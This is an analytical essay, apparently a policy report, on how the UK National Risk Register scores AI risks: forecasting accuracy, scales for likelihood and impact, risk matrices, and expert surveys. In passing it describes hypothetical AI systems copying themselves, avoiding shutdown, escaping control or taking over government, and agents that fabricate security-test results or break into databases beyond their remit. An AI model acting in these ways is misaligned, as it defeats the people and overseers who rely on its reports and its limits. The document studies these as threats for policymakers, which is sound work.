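In a 2022 tournament, the institute asked both groups for the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 12% among AI specialists and about 2% among superforecasters. If the risk were constant over time, the chance in any five years would be 0.8% by the specialists' estimate and 0.14% by the superforecasters', which would score 2 and 1 in the British register. A sixfold disagreement about the risk by 2100 would therefore become a difference of one point. Most participants presumably expected the danger to grow, so a constant rate is unrealistic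 and both near-term figures should be lower.

The groups argued for months and barely changed their estimates. In a later project, the institute brought together people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at about 20% and sceptics who put it at about 0.1%. They looked for evidence due by 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. The best candidate was a test showing that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down, but even that would have closed only a small part of the gap. More testing alone probably won't produce a likelihood score that everyone accepts.

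The institute has since checked the tournament's short-term predictions. Superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. In 2022 superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. On three other tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the actual results chances of 7% to 20%, and specialists gave them 21% to 44%.

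The pattern has continued. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, specialists did better but still underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd expected faster progress than most, but he predicted a top score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and models had reached 94% by September.

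This evidence is not enough reason for risk owners to ignore superforecasters and adopt the specialists' 12%. All these questions were about what AI can do or earn, and someone can be wrong about mathematics tests but right that societies usually contain disasters. In the 2022 tournament, people more worried about extinction were no more accurate on the short-term questions than those less worried. People who choose to work on AI might also be more inclined to think it very important.

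The record does justify a narrower correction, which is that risk owners should assume capabilities will arrive sooner than their advisers expect. In a 2025 study of biological risk by the same institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most experts expected that to happen after 2030, but when researchers ran the test, a model released in April 2025 had already done it. Over two years, the two chances are 0.6% and 3%, so the register score would rise from 2 to 3 as soon as the risk owner learned the result.

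The experts were estimating a worldwide risk, and the novice trial is a reason to doubt that doing well on such a test makes an attack five times as likely. Asking for conditional estimates is still good practice, because a risk owner who records "2 now, 3 if this test is passed" can update the score without convening a new panel each time a model comes out.

### The government's 2023 forecast

In October 2023, just before it hosted the first international AI safety summit, the British government published a short assessment of how generative AI would affect safety and security by 2025. The assessment, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, used the probability yardstick, so some of its claims can be scored against what happened.

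Three of the assessment's forecasts have a clear probability, a deadline and a fairly clear outcome. It rated a slowdown in technical progress unlikely, and progress didn't slow. It rated openly available models highly unlikely to overtake the best commercial ones, and at the end of 2025 they were still four to eight months behind. It also rated generative AI unlikely to automate hacking fully, which was correct, but only narrowly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used the company's model to do 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

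One common measure of accuracy is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is zero, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. If we read each phrase as the midpoint of its probability range, the three claims score 0.07. That is a good result, but none of the three events happened, so someone who gave every event a 0% chance would have scored zero.

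The broader judgements hold up fairly well too. The assessment forecast that AI would strengthen existing threats more than create new ones, and the NCSC was still describing cyber attacks in those terms in November 2026. The assessment also rated it as almost certain that AI would let less skilled people carry out attacks that had been beyond them. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal selling ransomware that he apparently couldn't have written without AI. But the NCSC wrote in November 2026 that the AI hacking tools in circulation gave the typical attacker no new capability, so the effect may have been smaller than the forecast implied.

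The forecast that risks to political systems would become as significant as digital ones by 2025 probably overestimated the political danger. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found only 16 cases of AI-generated disinformation that went viral during the 2024 general election and no evidence that they affected the result. Slower damage to public trust is much harder to measure, and the forecast might look more accurate if that were included.

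Many of the other claims can't be scored for accuracy. The assessment stated that by 2026 synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion" of online content, but "could" doesn't correspond to a probability on the yardstick. The assessment also judged it almost certain that unanticipated threats would emerge, a prediction that was unlikely to be wrong. It didn't mention loss of control, which the government discussed in a separate paper.

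Register scores are easier to check because each is a range of percentages with a deadline. It is hard to judge a single score, since an event with a 3% chance will usually not happen whether the estimate was good or bad, but officials could check many scores together. If 30 independent entries each had a 10% chance, about three of the scenarios should occur within the assessment period. If none did for several periods in a row, or if ten did in one, the scores would need correcting, and the owners of new entries, such as one on AI agents, would know whether their colleagues tend to score too high or too low.

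## Scoring impact when harm could exceed the scale

After settling on a scenario's likelihood, a risk owner must estimate how much harm it would do. British officials score harm from 1 ("minor") to 5 ("catastrophic"), and the top score has no upper limit.

### From seven dimensions to one number

In the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023), officials assessed impact along seven dimensions:

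- human welfare, including deaths, injuries, illness and evacuation;
- behaviour, including public outrage;
- essential services, from transport and health care to food and water;
- the economy;
- the environment;
- security, including the police, the armed forces and the courts;
- international effects, such as damage to Britain's foreign relations.

Most dimensions contain several indicators. In the 2019 guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published, the human welfare indicators included deaths in the UK, British nationals killed or injured abroad, and people needing temporary shelter. The economy had only one. The risk owner scores each indicator from 0 to 5, according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm. The Cabinet Office then converts these scores into one overall score.

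Published accounts differ on how the dimension scores are combined into an overall score. John Beddington, a former government chief scientific adviser, told the House of Lords committee on extreme risks that the overall score was an average across the dimensions and was not meaningful. In the 2023 register, officials wrote only that they "combined" the scores. In its 2026 guide, the UK government described impact as "driven by the most severe consequences", which sounds closer to a maximum than an average.

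Using the average score instead of the maximum can reverse the order of two risks. Suppose one disaster scores 5 on human welfare and 1 on the other six dimensions, while another scores 3 on all seven. The first has an average of about 1.6 and a maximum of 5, and the second scores 3 either way. Averaging ranks disasters that do moderate damage on every dimension above those that do terrible damage on only one.

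Officials also group some sensitive risks, such as cyber attacks on infrastructure, and plot each group on the matrix at the average of its members' scores. Four attacks with impact scores of 2, 2, 3 and 5 would appear as a single 3, so someone reading the public register couldn't tell that one of them was catastrophic.

### Where the scale stops

The 2023 register gives example bands for three of the indicators.

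| Score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The printed casualty bands overlap slightly. Infosecurity Magazine reported limits for a "moderate" risk in the 2026 register that match those for a score of 3, so officials probably still use the same scale.

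The threshold for deaths rises about fivefold from one score to the next, but the threshold for costs rises tenfold. A score of 2 starts at 9 deaths or £10 million, which is about £1.1 million per death. A score of 5 starts at 1,001 deaths or £10 billion, which is about £10 million per death. If officials treat equal scores as equally bad, they value a death about nine times as highly at a score of 5 as at a score of 2. There may be a reason for this, but it isn't in the register.

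The larger problem is that the top band for deaths covers every number above 1,000. The pandemic scenario in the 2023 register uses the same rates of illness and death as the 2011 flu strategy and has up to 840,000 deaths. A disaster that killed 1,001 people would get the same score for deaths as that scenario. The next table shows what would happen if officials capped this band at 5,000 and added higher bands in fivefold steps.

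| Score | Deaths | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,001–5,000 | A disaster that only just reaches today's top band |
| 6 | 5,001–25,000 | |
| 7 | 25,001–125,000 | |
| 8 | 125,001–625,000 | Covid-19 in the UK |
| 9 | 625,001–3.1 million | The 2023 pandemic scenario |
| 10 | 3.1–15.6 million | |
| 11 | 15.6–78 million | The whole British population |

The pandemic would need four more bands. The whole population, about 67 million on the scenario's assumptions, is almost seven fivefold steps above 1,000 and would score 11. A steeper scale would need fewer bands. The House of Lords committee described each point in the 2019 assessment as a tenfold increase in impact, which would put the pandemic about three steps above 1,000 and the whole population about five.

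A ceiling on the scale also makes large errors look smaller. In a House of Lords (2023) debate, Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired the committee, compared the old projection of up to 100 deaths with the roughly 211,000 people Covid-19 had killed by then. That is an error of two points on the official scale for deaths, from 3 to 5, but five points on the longer scale.

*Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from the Business Continuity Institute, a professional body, reports that a pandemic and the loss of drinking water are the two most severe risks in the July 2026 register. Both score 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. According to the government's guide, a water outage could overwhelm the standard response if it hit hundreds of thousands of customers or lasted for weeks. In the pandemic scenario, more than 33 million people fall ill. Officials were able to raise the impact score for the loss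 of drinking water, which was in the lowest band in 2023, but they could not raise the pandemic's because it was already at the top of the scale.

### Two AI emergencies with the same score

In one invented scenario, an attacker uses AI to plan a chemical release in one city, and 1,200 people die. Hospitals elsewhere keep working, and the government can send help. In another, people lose control of AI systems, which then kill everyone in the country. Both scenarios score 5 for deaths, and if the most severe consequence determines the overall score, both score 5 overall.

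If experts gave each scenario a 0.1% chance, the two would also fall in the same box on the matrix, even though the expected number of deaths would be 1.2 for the first and about 67,000 for the second.

The lower levels of the scale distinguish AI emergencies quite well. Officials already split chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks into smaller, medium and larger ones, which scored 2, 3 and 5 in 2023. They could do the same for incidents involving AI agents, and the scores would separate incidents that kill a few people from those that kill a few hundred.

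The second scenario might never be scored, because a reasonable worst case excludes highly unlikely extremes. The ceiling makes that exclusion more likely. Once a scenario has passed 1,000 deaths, making it worse usually lowers its likelihood and can't raise its score for deaths. An author who wants the risk to appear prominent on the matrix therefore has a reason to stop just above 1,000 deaths.

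### Harms that the dimensions capture poorly

Adding more bands to the scale for deaths would not help in scoring an irreversible loss of political control. If AI systems, or a small group of people directing them, took over the decisions of government without killing anyone, and voters could not reverse it, the risk owner could give the scenario a high score for security. After Covid-19, officials also added an indicator for the government's ability to deliver services, but it would probably not measure the main harm, since pensions might still arrive on time after the takeover.

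Public outrage is an even worse guide in this case. If the systems had persuaded people to accept the change, or people hadn't noticed it, there might be no outrage. The takeover could then score 0 for deaths, the economy, the environment and behaviour. Under the 2019 guidance, a risk that scores 0 in several categories is unlikely to qualify for the assessment. Duration counts towards the scores, but a harm that lasts 20 years and one that never ends could both reach the maximum.

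The German risk researcher Ortwin Renn devised a classification that deals with this better. The House of Lords committee said that it uses nine criteria, including how long the damage lasts, whether it is reversible and how long it takes to appear. One of its classes, "Pandora's box", is for risks whose likelihood and impact are both uncertain and whose damage would be wide-ranging, persistent and irreversible. A severe loss of control over AI closely fits that description. Renn told the committee that Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use variations of his system.

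The British scale also omits **harm to future people**. The indicator counts deaths that officials can attribute directly to the incident, so it leaves out people who would never be born. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between those two outcomes is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because extinction would end everything that later generations might have done. Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give future people.

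The third omission is **harm abroad**. Officials focus mainly on domestic effects, even when the event happens in another country. In 2023 they scored a humanitarian crisis caused by a natural disaster overseas at 3, although the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami killed more than 200,000 people. In the 2026 register, a nuclear miscalculation that doesn't involve Britain or its allies scores 4, while the loss of drinking water scores 5.

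A domestic focus is reasonable for a document that tells British councils and hospitals what to prepare for, but less suitable for assessing a danger that would cross borders. Britain has less than 1% of the world's population, so a British estimate of deaths from a worldwide AI disaster would leave out more than 99% of them. If every country counted only its own dead, each government would undervalue precautions that mainly protect people elsewhere.

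### Would a longer scale change any plans?

Emergency planners have a good reply to much of this. A score of 5 already means that the disaster would overwhelm the normal response, and a score of 9 or 11 would not increase their capacity to respond. They also don't plan from the score alone, since the planning assumptions include details such as an estimated number of deaths, which can be used to plan mortuaries. The UK's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) defends planning for common consequences and adds that departments build more specific capabilities for the most damaging risks.

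The reply is right about the far end of the scale, since hospitals would make the same plans for 20 million deaths as for 60 million. It is less convincing near 1,000 deaths, because about 1,800 people die in the UK on an ordinary day. A further 1,001 deaths could overwhelm one city's hospitals and mortuaries, but neighbouring areas could help. The pandemic scenario would add about 3,100 deaths a day for nine months, and every area would need help at once. These emergencies need different plans, so at least the first few missing bands would be useful to responders.

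The reply fails for decisions about prevention. Suppose a safety measure costs £100 million and reduces the chance of a disaster by 1 in 10,000.

| Deaths if the disaster happens | Expected deaths avoided | Cost per death avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 0.1 | £1 billion |
| 840,000 | 84 | £1.2 million |
| 67 million | 6,700 | £15,000 |

All three disasters score 5 for deaths. The measure would be very poor value for money against the first, reasonable value against the second and excellent value against the third. A minister who knew only the impact score and the change in likelihood couldn't tell which case applied.

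Governments have to prevent disasters that are too large for any response, which is a reason to record how large they would be, even if planners could argue that the register is for responding to emergencies and that ministers decide about prevention elsewhere. Mark Walport, another former chief scientific adviser, told the Lords committee that a good register should prompt thinking about prevention as well as response. He said the government used its assessment fairly effectively for handling emergencies and clearing up afterwards, but only "variably" for prevention. Patrick Vallance, who held the post at the time, sensibly warned decision-makers against reading the priority of a risk straight off the matrix, though a busy minister may have little else to go on.

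### What critics proposed and how the government answered

The Lords committee wanted to change more than the scale. Piers Millett, an expert on biological security, told it that people get caught up in likelihood and forget that some very rare events are too damaging to set aside. The committee concluded that the matrix might create false confidence, and recommended several changes that bear on extreme harms:

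- organising the assessment around common consequences, with a separate short list of very high-consequence risks;
- grouping risks by Renn's classes;
- adding a second matrix that plots impact against vulnerability;
- looking 15 years ahead for unlikely risks and for the most significant ones.

The short list is the most useful of these for AI. Officials could put a severe loss of control on it even if they couldn't tell whether its chance was 0.1% or 1%, and could describe the full harm in words and numbers. The vulnerability matrix would help too, because people can study how well hospitals or data centres would withstand an AI incident even when they disagree about its likelihood.

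Ministers agreed with the recommendation in principle in March 2022, but promised only to consider a greater focus on vulnerability and to give "due consideration" to Renn's classes. The new assessment period was five years, well short of 15. Ministers did not commit to the short list or respond to Beddington's criticism of the average. The 2023 register still had one combined score with a maximum of 5.

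The New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson argued in *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk* that national risk assessments leave out almost all the largest risks, namely global catastrophes and *existential* threats (those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects). Using a demonstration set of risks, they showed that rankings depend on the time horizon, discount rate, scenario and decision rule, choices that governments rarely justify.

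The first two choices can matter a great deal. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year has about a 0.5% chance of happening within five years, but nearly a 10% chance within a century. The discount rate determines how much less a future harm counts than a present one. At 3.5% a year, a death 50 years from now counts for less than a fifth of a death today.

Boyd and Wilson deliberately made their conclusion harder to reach by applying substantial discount rates and counting harm only to people alive at the time. They still found the largest risks important enough to belong in national registers, so their case doesn't depend on Parfit's view of future generations. In a hypothetical example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the whole British population means 6,700 expected deaths, while a 10% chance of a disaster that kills 1,001 people means about 100. Halving the first figure to allow for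 discounting would still leave it more than 30 times the second.

The probability is the weak point of this calculation. If the true chance were 1 in 10 million, the expected deaths would fall to fewer than seven, and nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart for an AI catastrophe. Because of such uncertainty, Boyd and Wilson recommended that governments discuss their assumptions openly with experts and the public, using an interactive tool that shows how changing them affects the results. People could then see how much of a ranking came from evidence and how much from a choice about what to count, although the probability would remain uncertain.

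Assessing the largest risks in a separate document, like the American assessment that RAND (2024) carried out, avoids scoring extinction and a burst water main on the same five-point scale. However, the officials who run the ordinary register can then leave the largest risks to somebody else. Britain could reduce the problem with the scale more easily by keeping its five scores and adding, beside each score of 5, the estimated range of deaths and whether the country could recover.

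## Ranking AI against other national risks

Once a risk owner has scored a scenario for likelihood and impact, officials can plot it on the risk matrix, a five-by-five grid that also includes floods, terrorist attacks and power cuts. The grid is easy to read as a ranking. The UK government wrote in its 2026 guide that its common scales let people compare threats accurately and prioritise their actions. If officials added an entry for AI agents, ministers and journalists would probably ask how it ranked against pandemics and storms.

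### How the matrix works

Likelihood runs along the bottom of the matrix and impact runs up the side. Both scales are logarithmic, so a scenario one step further right is about five times as likely, and a scenario one step higher is about five times as deadly. The UK Government explained in 2025 that it chose these scales to fit very large differences on one grid. It draws the boxes larger towards the top right as a reminder that the scales are logarithmic.

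The July 2026 matrix shows 95 risks at 73 numbered positions, mainly because officials group the most sensitive risks together. Many of the positions share a box. An entry for AI agents that scored 4 on both scales would share a box with seven others: severe space weather, extreme cold, an outbreak of an emerging disease, accidental disruption of space services, deliberate disruption of space services, disruption to data infrastructure, and digital resilience failure. Readers could not tell from the matrix which of the eight was the worst.

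Under the 2019 guidance, a risk's colour on the risk matrix helped to decide whether it got its own plan. Local planners use colours in a similar way. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) uses the national likelihood bands and a four-colour key running from low to critical. Two scenarios with almost the same likelihood and impact can end up with different kinds of plan if a colour boundary runs between them.

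The combined matrix also leaves out the uncertainty in each risk's scores. It shows each risk only as a number in a box, while the risk's own page has lines showing how far its scores might be wrong. Infosecurity Magazine reported that officials put the impact of a digital outage anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. Its likelihood also has a wide range, and together the two ranges cover nine of the 25 boxes. Those nine boxes hold more than half of the positions on the matrix.

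When officials group risks, they average the likelihood scores as well as the impact scores, which can understate the chance that at least one of the risks occurs. Suppose a group contains four independent attacks, each with a 10% chance. The group's average likelihood score is 4, but the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, which would score 5. Also, if AI raised the likelihood score of one attack in a group of eight by one point, the average would rise by only an eighth of a point and would usually round to the same number. This matters for AI because "cyber attacks on infrastructure" is one of the grouped entries.

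### Why a higher box can hold a smaller risk

The usual way to rank risks is by expected harm. The table compares the expected deaths from four invented scenarios.

| Chance | Deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | 201 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 24% | 200 | 4 | 3 | 48 |
| 0.1% | 840,000 | 1 | 5 | 840 |
| 30% | 500 | 5 | 4 | 150 |

The scenario with 201 deaths is one box above the scenario with 200, although it has only about a fifth of the expected deaths. The last two rows are more worrying because a reader might easily pass over the 0.1% scenario, in the far left column, for the one with a 30% chance, which has less than a fifth of the expected deaths.

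Because both scales rise in roughly fivefold steps, adding each risk's two scores together shows whether the boxes are enough to rank two risks. If one total is at least two points higher, that risk has more expected deaths. If the totals are equal or differ by one, either risk could have more expected deaths.

This test can be applied to the 65 positions on the 2026 matrix with an impact score of 2, 3 or 4 if each impact score is treated as a score for deaths. In about half of the 2,080 pairs of positions, the boxes don't determine which risk is larger.

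The test fails in the open-ended bands, where the worst AI scenarios would go. In the box for a likelihood score of 1 and an impact score of 5, a scenario that barely met the old minimum likelihood and killed 1,001 people would have 0.05 expected deaths. One with a 0.2% chance of killing the whole population would have 134,000. A reader who knows only that a loss of control is in that box can't tell where its expected deaths fall in this range, which spans a factor of about 2.7 million.

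### Cox, Vlek and the replies

The risk analyst Tony Cox set out the general case against such grids in his 2008 paper "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He also showed that, if red must always mean a larger risk than green, no box in the lowest-likelihood column can be red, because that column includes chances close to zero. Under this rule, an AI catastrophe with a likelihood score of 1 cannot be red, however many people it would kill.

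Cox's harshest conclusion was that a matrix can be worse than choosing at random when the more severe hazards are also the rarer ones. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, the grid divides each at 0.5, and every hazard's two scores add up to 0.75. A hazard that scores 0.375 on both scales falls in the lowest box, and its likelihood times its severity is 0.14. One that scores 0.6 and 0.15 falls in a higher box, but its product is 0.09. Every hazard in the lowest box has a larger product than every hazard outside it.

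In 2013, the Dutch psychologist Charles Vlek evaluated the Dutch and British national risk assessments. He questioned how reliably experts can score such different scenarios and whether it makes sense to combine their various harms into one measure. He wanted assessors to learn from decision theory, which compares courses of action rather than dangers.

Defenders of matrices have mostly replied by proposing improvements. E. S. Levine argued in 2012 for logarithmic axes. On these, scenarios with equal expected harm lie along straight diagonal lines, which the colour zones can follow. Nijs Jan Duijm, a safety researcher, accepted much of the criticism in 2015 and recommended plotting risks on continuous scales instead of in boxes. The British matrix already has logarithmic axes, and it settles about half of the pairs in its middle rows, compared with less than a tenth for Cox's typical matrix.

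The 2026 matrix also seems to avoid the case that Cox thought worst, in which more severe risks are less likely. The average likelihood score is 3.2 for risks with an impact score of 4, 2.8 for those with a 3 and 2.9 for those with a 2. This is probably because officials filter out mild, unlikely risks before they draw the matrix.

A rough ranking is often enough. A council choosing six emergencies for its training programme can use the matrix to see that a pandemic matters more than a rail accident. The matrix is much less useful for deciding whether AI risks should get more money than flood defence.

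### Emergencies that happen together

Each position on the matrix represents one scenario, so the way officials divide a risk can change how important it looks. The three linked flood scenarios, for example, are all in the 1–5% column. If each had a 3% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 8.7%, and a single entry for flooding would move up a column. AI would also look like a smaller risk if officials divided it into many narrow entries.

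In a *compound* emergency, two or more risks happen at once and make each other worse. In a *cascade*, one failure causes the next. The government's guide describes a national power outage as a cascade that spreads quickly through water, communications and transport. Officials revised that scenario after a cascading voltage surge cut power across Spain and Portugal in 2025. The guide also advises companies to check how their plans would work if several emergencies, such as power and water outages, happened together.

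Two emergencies are very unlikely to coincide if their causes are independent. Suppose a power failure and a cyber attack on hospitals each have a 10% chance of happening once in five years. The chance of both is 1%, and the chance that they start within two weeks of each other is about 0.015%, or 1 in 6,500. Now suppose the same attacker can cause both, and half of the power failures are part of a joint attack. The chance of a double emergency rises to 5%, more than 300 times as high. Both risks would stay in the same boxes on the risk matrix, because each still has a 10% chance of happening.

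AI could make the second case more common. A group of human hackers can attack only a few organisations at a time, but copies of one AI agent could attack many at once. A weakness in widely used software has the same effect, since an attacker who finds it can use it wherever the software runs.

### AI as a factor in many entries

The government treats AI mainly as something that changes other risks. This is sensible for planning, but it makes AI very hard to rank, because its effects are spread over many risks and each effect may be too small to change a risk's score.

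Suppose AI raises the chance of each of 20 independent risks from 10% to 12% over the assessment period. All 20 stay in the 5–25% band, so no score changes, but the expected number of emergencies rises from 2.0 to 2.4. The table adds a case in which the risks have a common cause. There is a 1-in-5 chance that a breakthrough in AI raises every risk to 20%, and otherwise each stays at 10%.

| | Expected emergencies | Chance of four or more | Chance of six or more |
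|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 2.0 | 13% | 1.1% |
| AI raises each risk to 12% | 2.4 | 21% | 2.6% |
| Possible breakthrough | 2.4 | 22% | 4.8% |

Emergency services can usually cope with two crises in five years but might not cope with six. The chance of six or more rises much faster than the average number of crises, especially if the crises share a cause. Every risk would still score 4 after the breakthrough, so the old and new matrices would look the same.

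Epidemiologists face a similar problem with smoking, which contributes to many diseases that are counted separately. They estimate how many deaths would not have happened without it. Officials could do the same by asking every risk owner for two likelihoods, with and without recent advances in AI, and adding up the differences. In the example, AI would account for 0.4 emergencies. A separate entry for AI agents with a 5% chance would add only 0.05, so people who debate only whether AI should have its own entry could miss most of the risk.

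The published rule that risk owners must show how AI feeds into their entries doesn't oblige anyone to add the answers together.

### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

There is now a real example of one AI development that may affect many entries. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, released on 5 December 2026, reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

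The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that British officials had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. The officials too saw no immediate threat.

Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets a computer check that a command or a software update is genuine. Many of the services in the register depend on it. The 2025 edition has separate entries for cyber attacks on gas, electricity, civil nuclear sites, fuel, health care, transport, telecoms and a retail bank, and the 2026 edition added water and data infrastructure. These ten entries have owners in several departments.

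Raising all ten scores would be premature, because the effect depends on which algorithms are weak and how soon attackers can exploit them. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that one standard widely used in online finance had not been broken, so the entry for banks may need less revision than others. But all ten risk owners could reasonably conclude that the discovery doesn't change their own score, even if the country's total risk has risen noticeably.

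The same applies to the remedy. If switching to the new standards cut the chance of each of ten attacks by two percentage points, the country could expect 0.2 fewer attacks. Each owner would see only a tenth of that benefit and might decide to delay the switch.

### An Australian survey on the British scale

In August 2025 the Australian charity Good Ancestors published the *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test*, which applied the British method to AI in Australia. It remains one of the few attempts to score several AI risks on a national register's scale. The charity described the survey in Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government on cyber security. Its experts assessed five threats:

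- **unreliable agent actions**, in which an AI agent pursues the right goal incompetently, for example by inventing the results of a security test;
- **unauthorised agent actions**, in which an agent competently pursues a goal its user didn't intend, such as breaking into a confidential database to complete some market research;
- **open-weight misuse**, in which people remove the safeguards from a model that anyone can download;
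- **access to dangerous capabilities**, in which a model helps people to carry out cyber attacks or build biological, chemical or other weapons;
- **loss of control**, in which an AI system escapes human control, for example by copying or improving itself.

Sixty-four experts took part, with backgrounds in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law. *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), the press release from Australians for AI Safety, said they came from universities, law firms and AI labs. Neither document explains how Good Ancestors recruited them. This omission matters because the charity campaigns for stronger AI laws, and people who already share its concerns may have been more likely to accept an invitation.

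The experts assessed how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, how severe the harm would be if it happened, and whether the government's current measures were adequate. The table gives the percentage of experts who chose each answer.

| Threat | At least a 55% chance of moderate harm | 41 or more deaths, or equivalent | Measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
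| Unreliable agent actions | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Open-weight misuse | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 84% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 93% |

The experts thought the most likely threats would be among the less severe. Fifty-four per cent expected a loss of control to be catastrophic, meaning more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties or A$20 billion in damage. The figure was 42% for dangerous capabilities, 17% for open-weight misuse and 9% for unauthorised agents.

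*AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) reports the survey's overall estimates for two of the threats. The estimated chance of harm from dangerous capabilities was 40–50%, with 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion in damage a year. The estimated chance for loss of control was 10–20%. The experts ranked dangerous capabilities as the highest policy priority among the threats.

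That order could change because the scale has no upper limit. If harm from dangerous capabilities has a 45% chance and kills 450 people, which is near the geometric middle of its band, it has about 200 expected deaths. A loss of control with a 15% chance would have more expected deaths if it killed more than about 1,350 people, and many of the experts who chose "catastrophic" presumably had a far higher number in mind.

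### Is a loss of control comparable to a pandemic?

The paper compared its results with the British register. It concluded that a loss of control was comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence, and that all five AI threats exceeded traditional risks such as terrorist attacks on public transport.

The Australian and British likelihoods aren't comparable because they measure the chances of different things. The Australian 10–20% is the chance of at least "moderate" harm, which could be as little as 9 deaths or A$20 million in damage. The British 5–25% for a pandemic is the chance of the reasonable worst-case scenario, in which half the population falls ill. The severity labels are misleading too, because the Australian "moderate" band starts at 9 deaths, which the British scale calls "limited" and scores 2.

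The Australian question would give familiar risks much higher likelihoods than the British matrix does. The British matrix puts river flooding in the 1–5% column because its scenario is a flood that overwhelms defences in several regions, but the chance of some flood in Britain causing £10 million of damage in five years is close to 100%. Infectious disease would almost certainly pass the Australian threshold too, since ordinary flu kills far more than nine people every winter.

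The likelihood of a catastrophic loss of control depends on what share of harmful incidents would become catastrophic. If the chance of at least moderate harm is 15% and half of such incidents would kill more than 1,000 people, the chance of a catastrophe is 7.5%, which scores 4, the same as a pandemic. If one in ten would, the chance is 1.5% and the score is 3. If one in 100 would, the chance is 0.15% and the score is 1. This share can't be taken from the 54% of experts who expected a catastrophe, because a percentage of experts is not a probability.

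The comparison of consequences is also loose. Both risks get the top score, but the experts only had to expect more than 1,000 deaths to give it, while the 2023 British pandemic scenario had up to 840,000, equivalent to about 350,000 in a country of Australia's size. However, the survey may understate how bad a loss of control could be, because the experts judged how severe the harm would be if it occurred, while a British official would describe the worst plausible version, which should be worse than the typical one.

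The claim about terrorism also compares different periods, because British officials score the likelihood of attacks over two years and the survey covered five. None of this proves that a pandemic is the larger risk. The survey is better evidence that most of these experts thought Australia was unprepared, and that few thought a loss of control was too unlikely to plan for.

### What 272 experts said about catastrophe

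A larger study avoided the main fault by asking about each level of harm separately. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each risk, the experts divided their probability for the next five years among five levels of severity. The top level included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses worldwide.

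If organisations and governments took no additional measures, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. They gave the highest average severity jointly to AI systems with dangerous capabilities and to competitive races between developers or states. They put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for the first and 16.6% for the second, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the study doesn't establish which should rank first.

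The percentages are hard to take literally. If 18 independent risks each have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other six at least 5%, the chance that at least one happens within five years is about 89% or higher. The categories overlap, which lowers the figure somewhat. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

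The definition of catastrophe probably explains more. The scale equates a loss of $100 billion with a million deaths, which amounts to $100,000 per death. The loss would be less than a thousandth of the world's annual output, while a million deaths would be one of the worst disasters in decades. The thresholds for the top British band imply about £10 million per death, roughly a hundred times as much. An expert thinking about money could therefore quite easily rate a risk as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors may not be equivalent, and they describe the results as a summary of belief rather than of real-world frequencies.

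If a British official copied these estimates into the register without adjusting the definition, most of the AI risks would fall in the same box as a pandemic. That would make AI look very important, but it wouldn't help rank the AI risks against one another.

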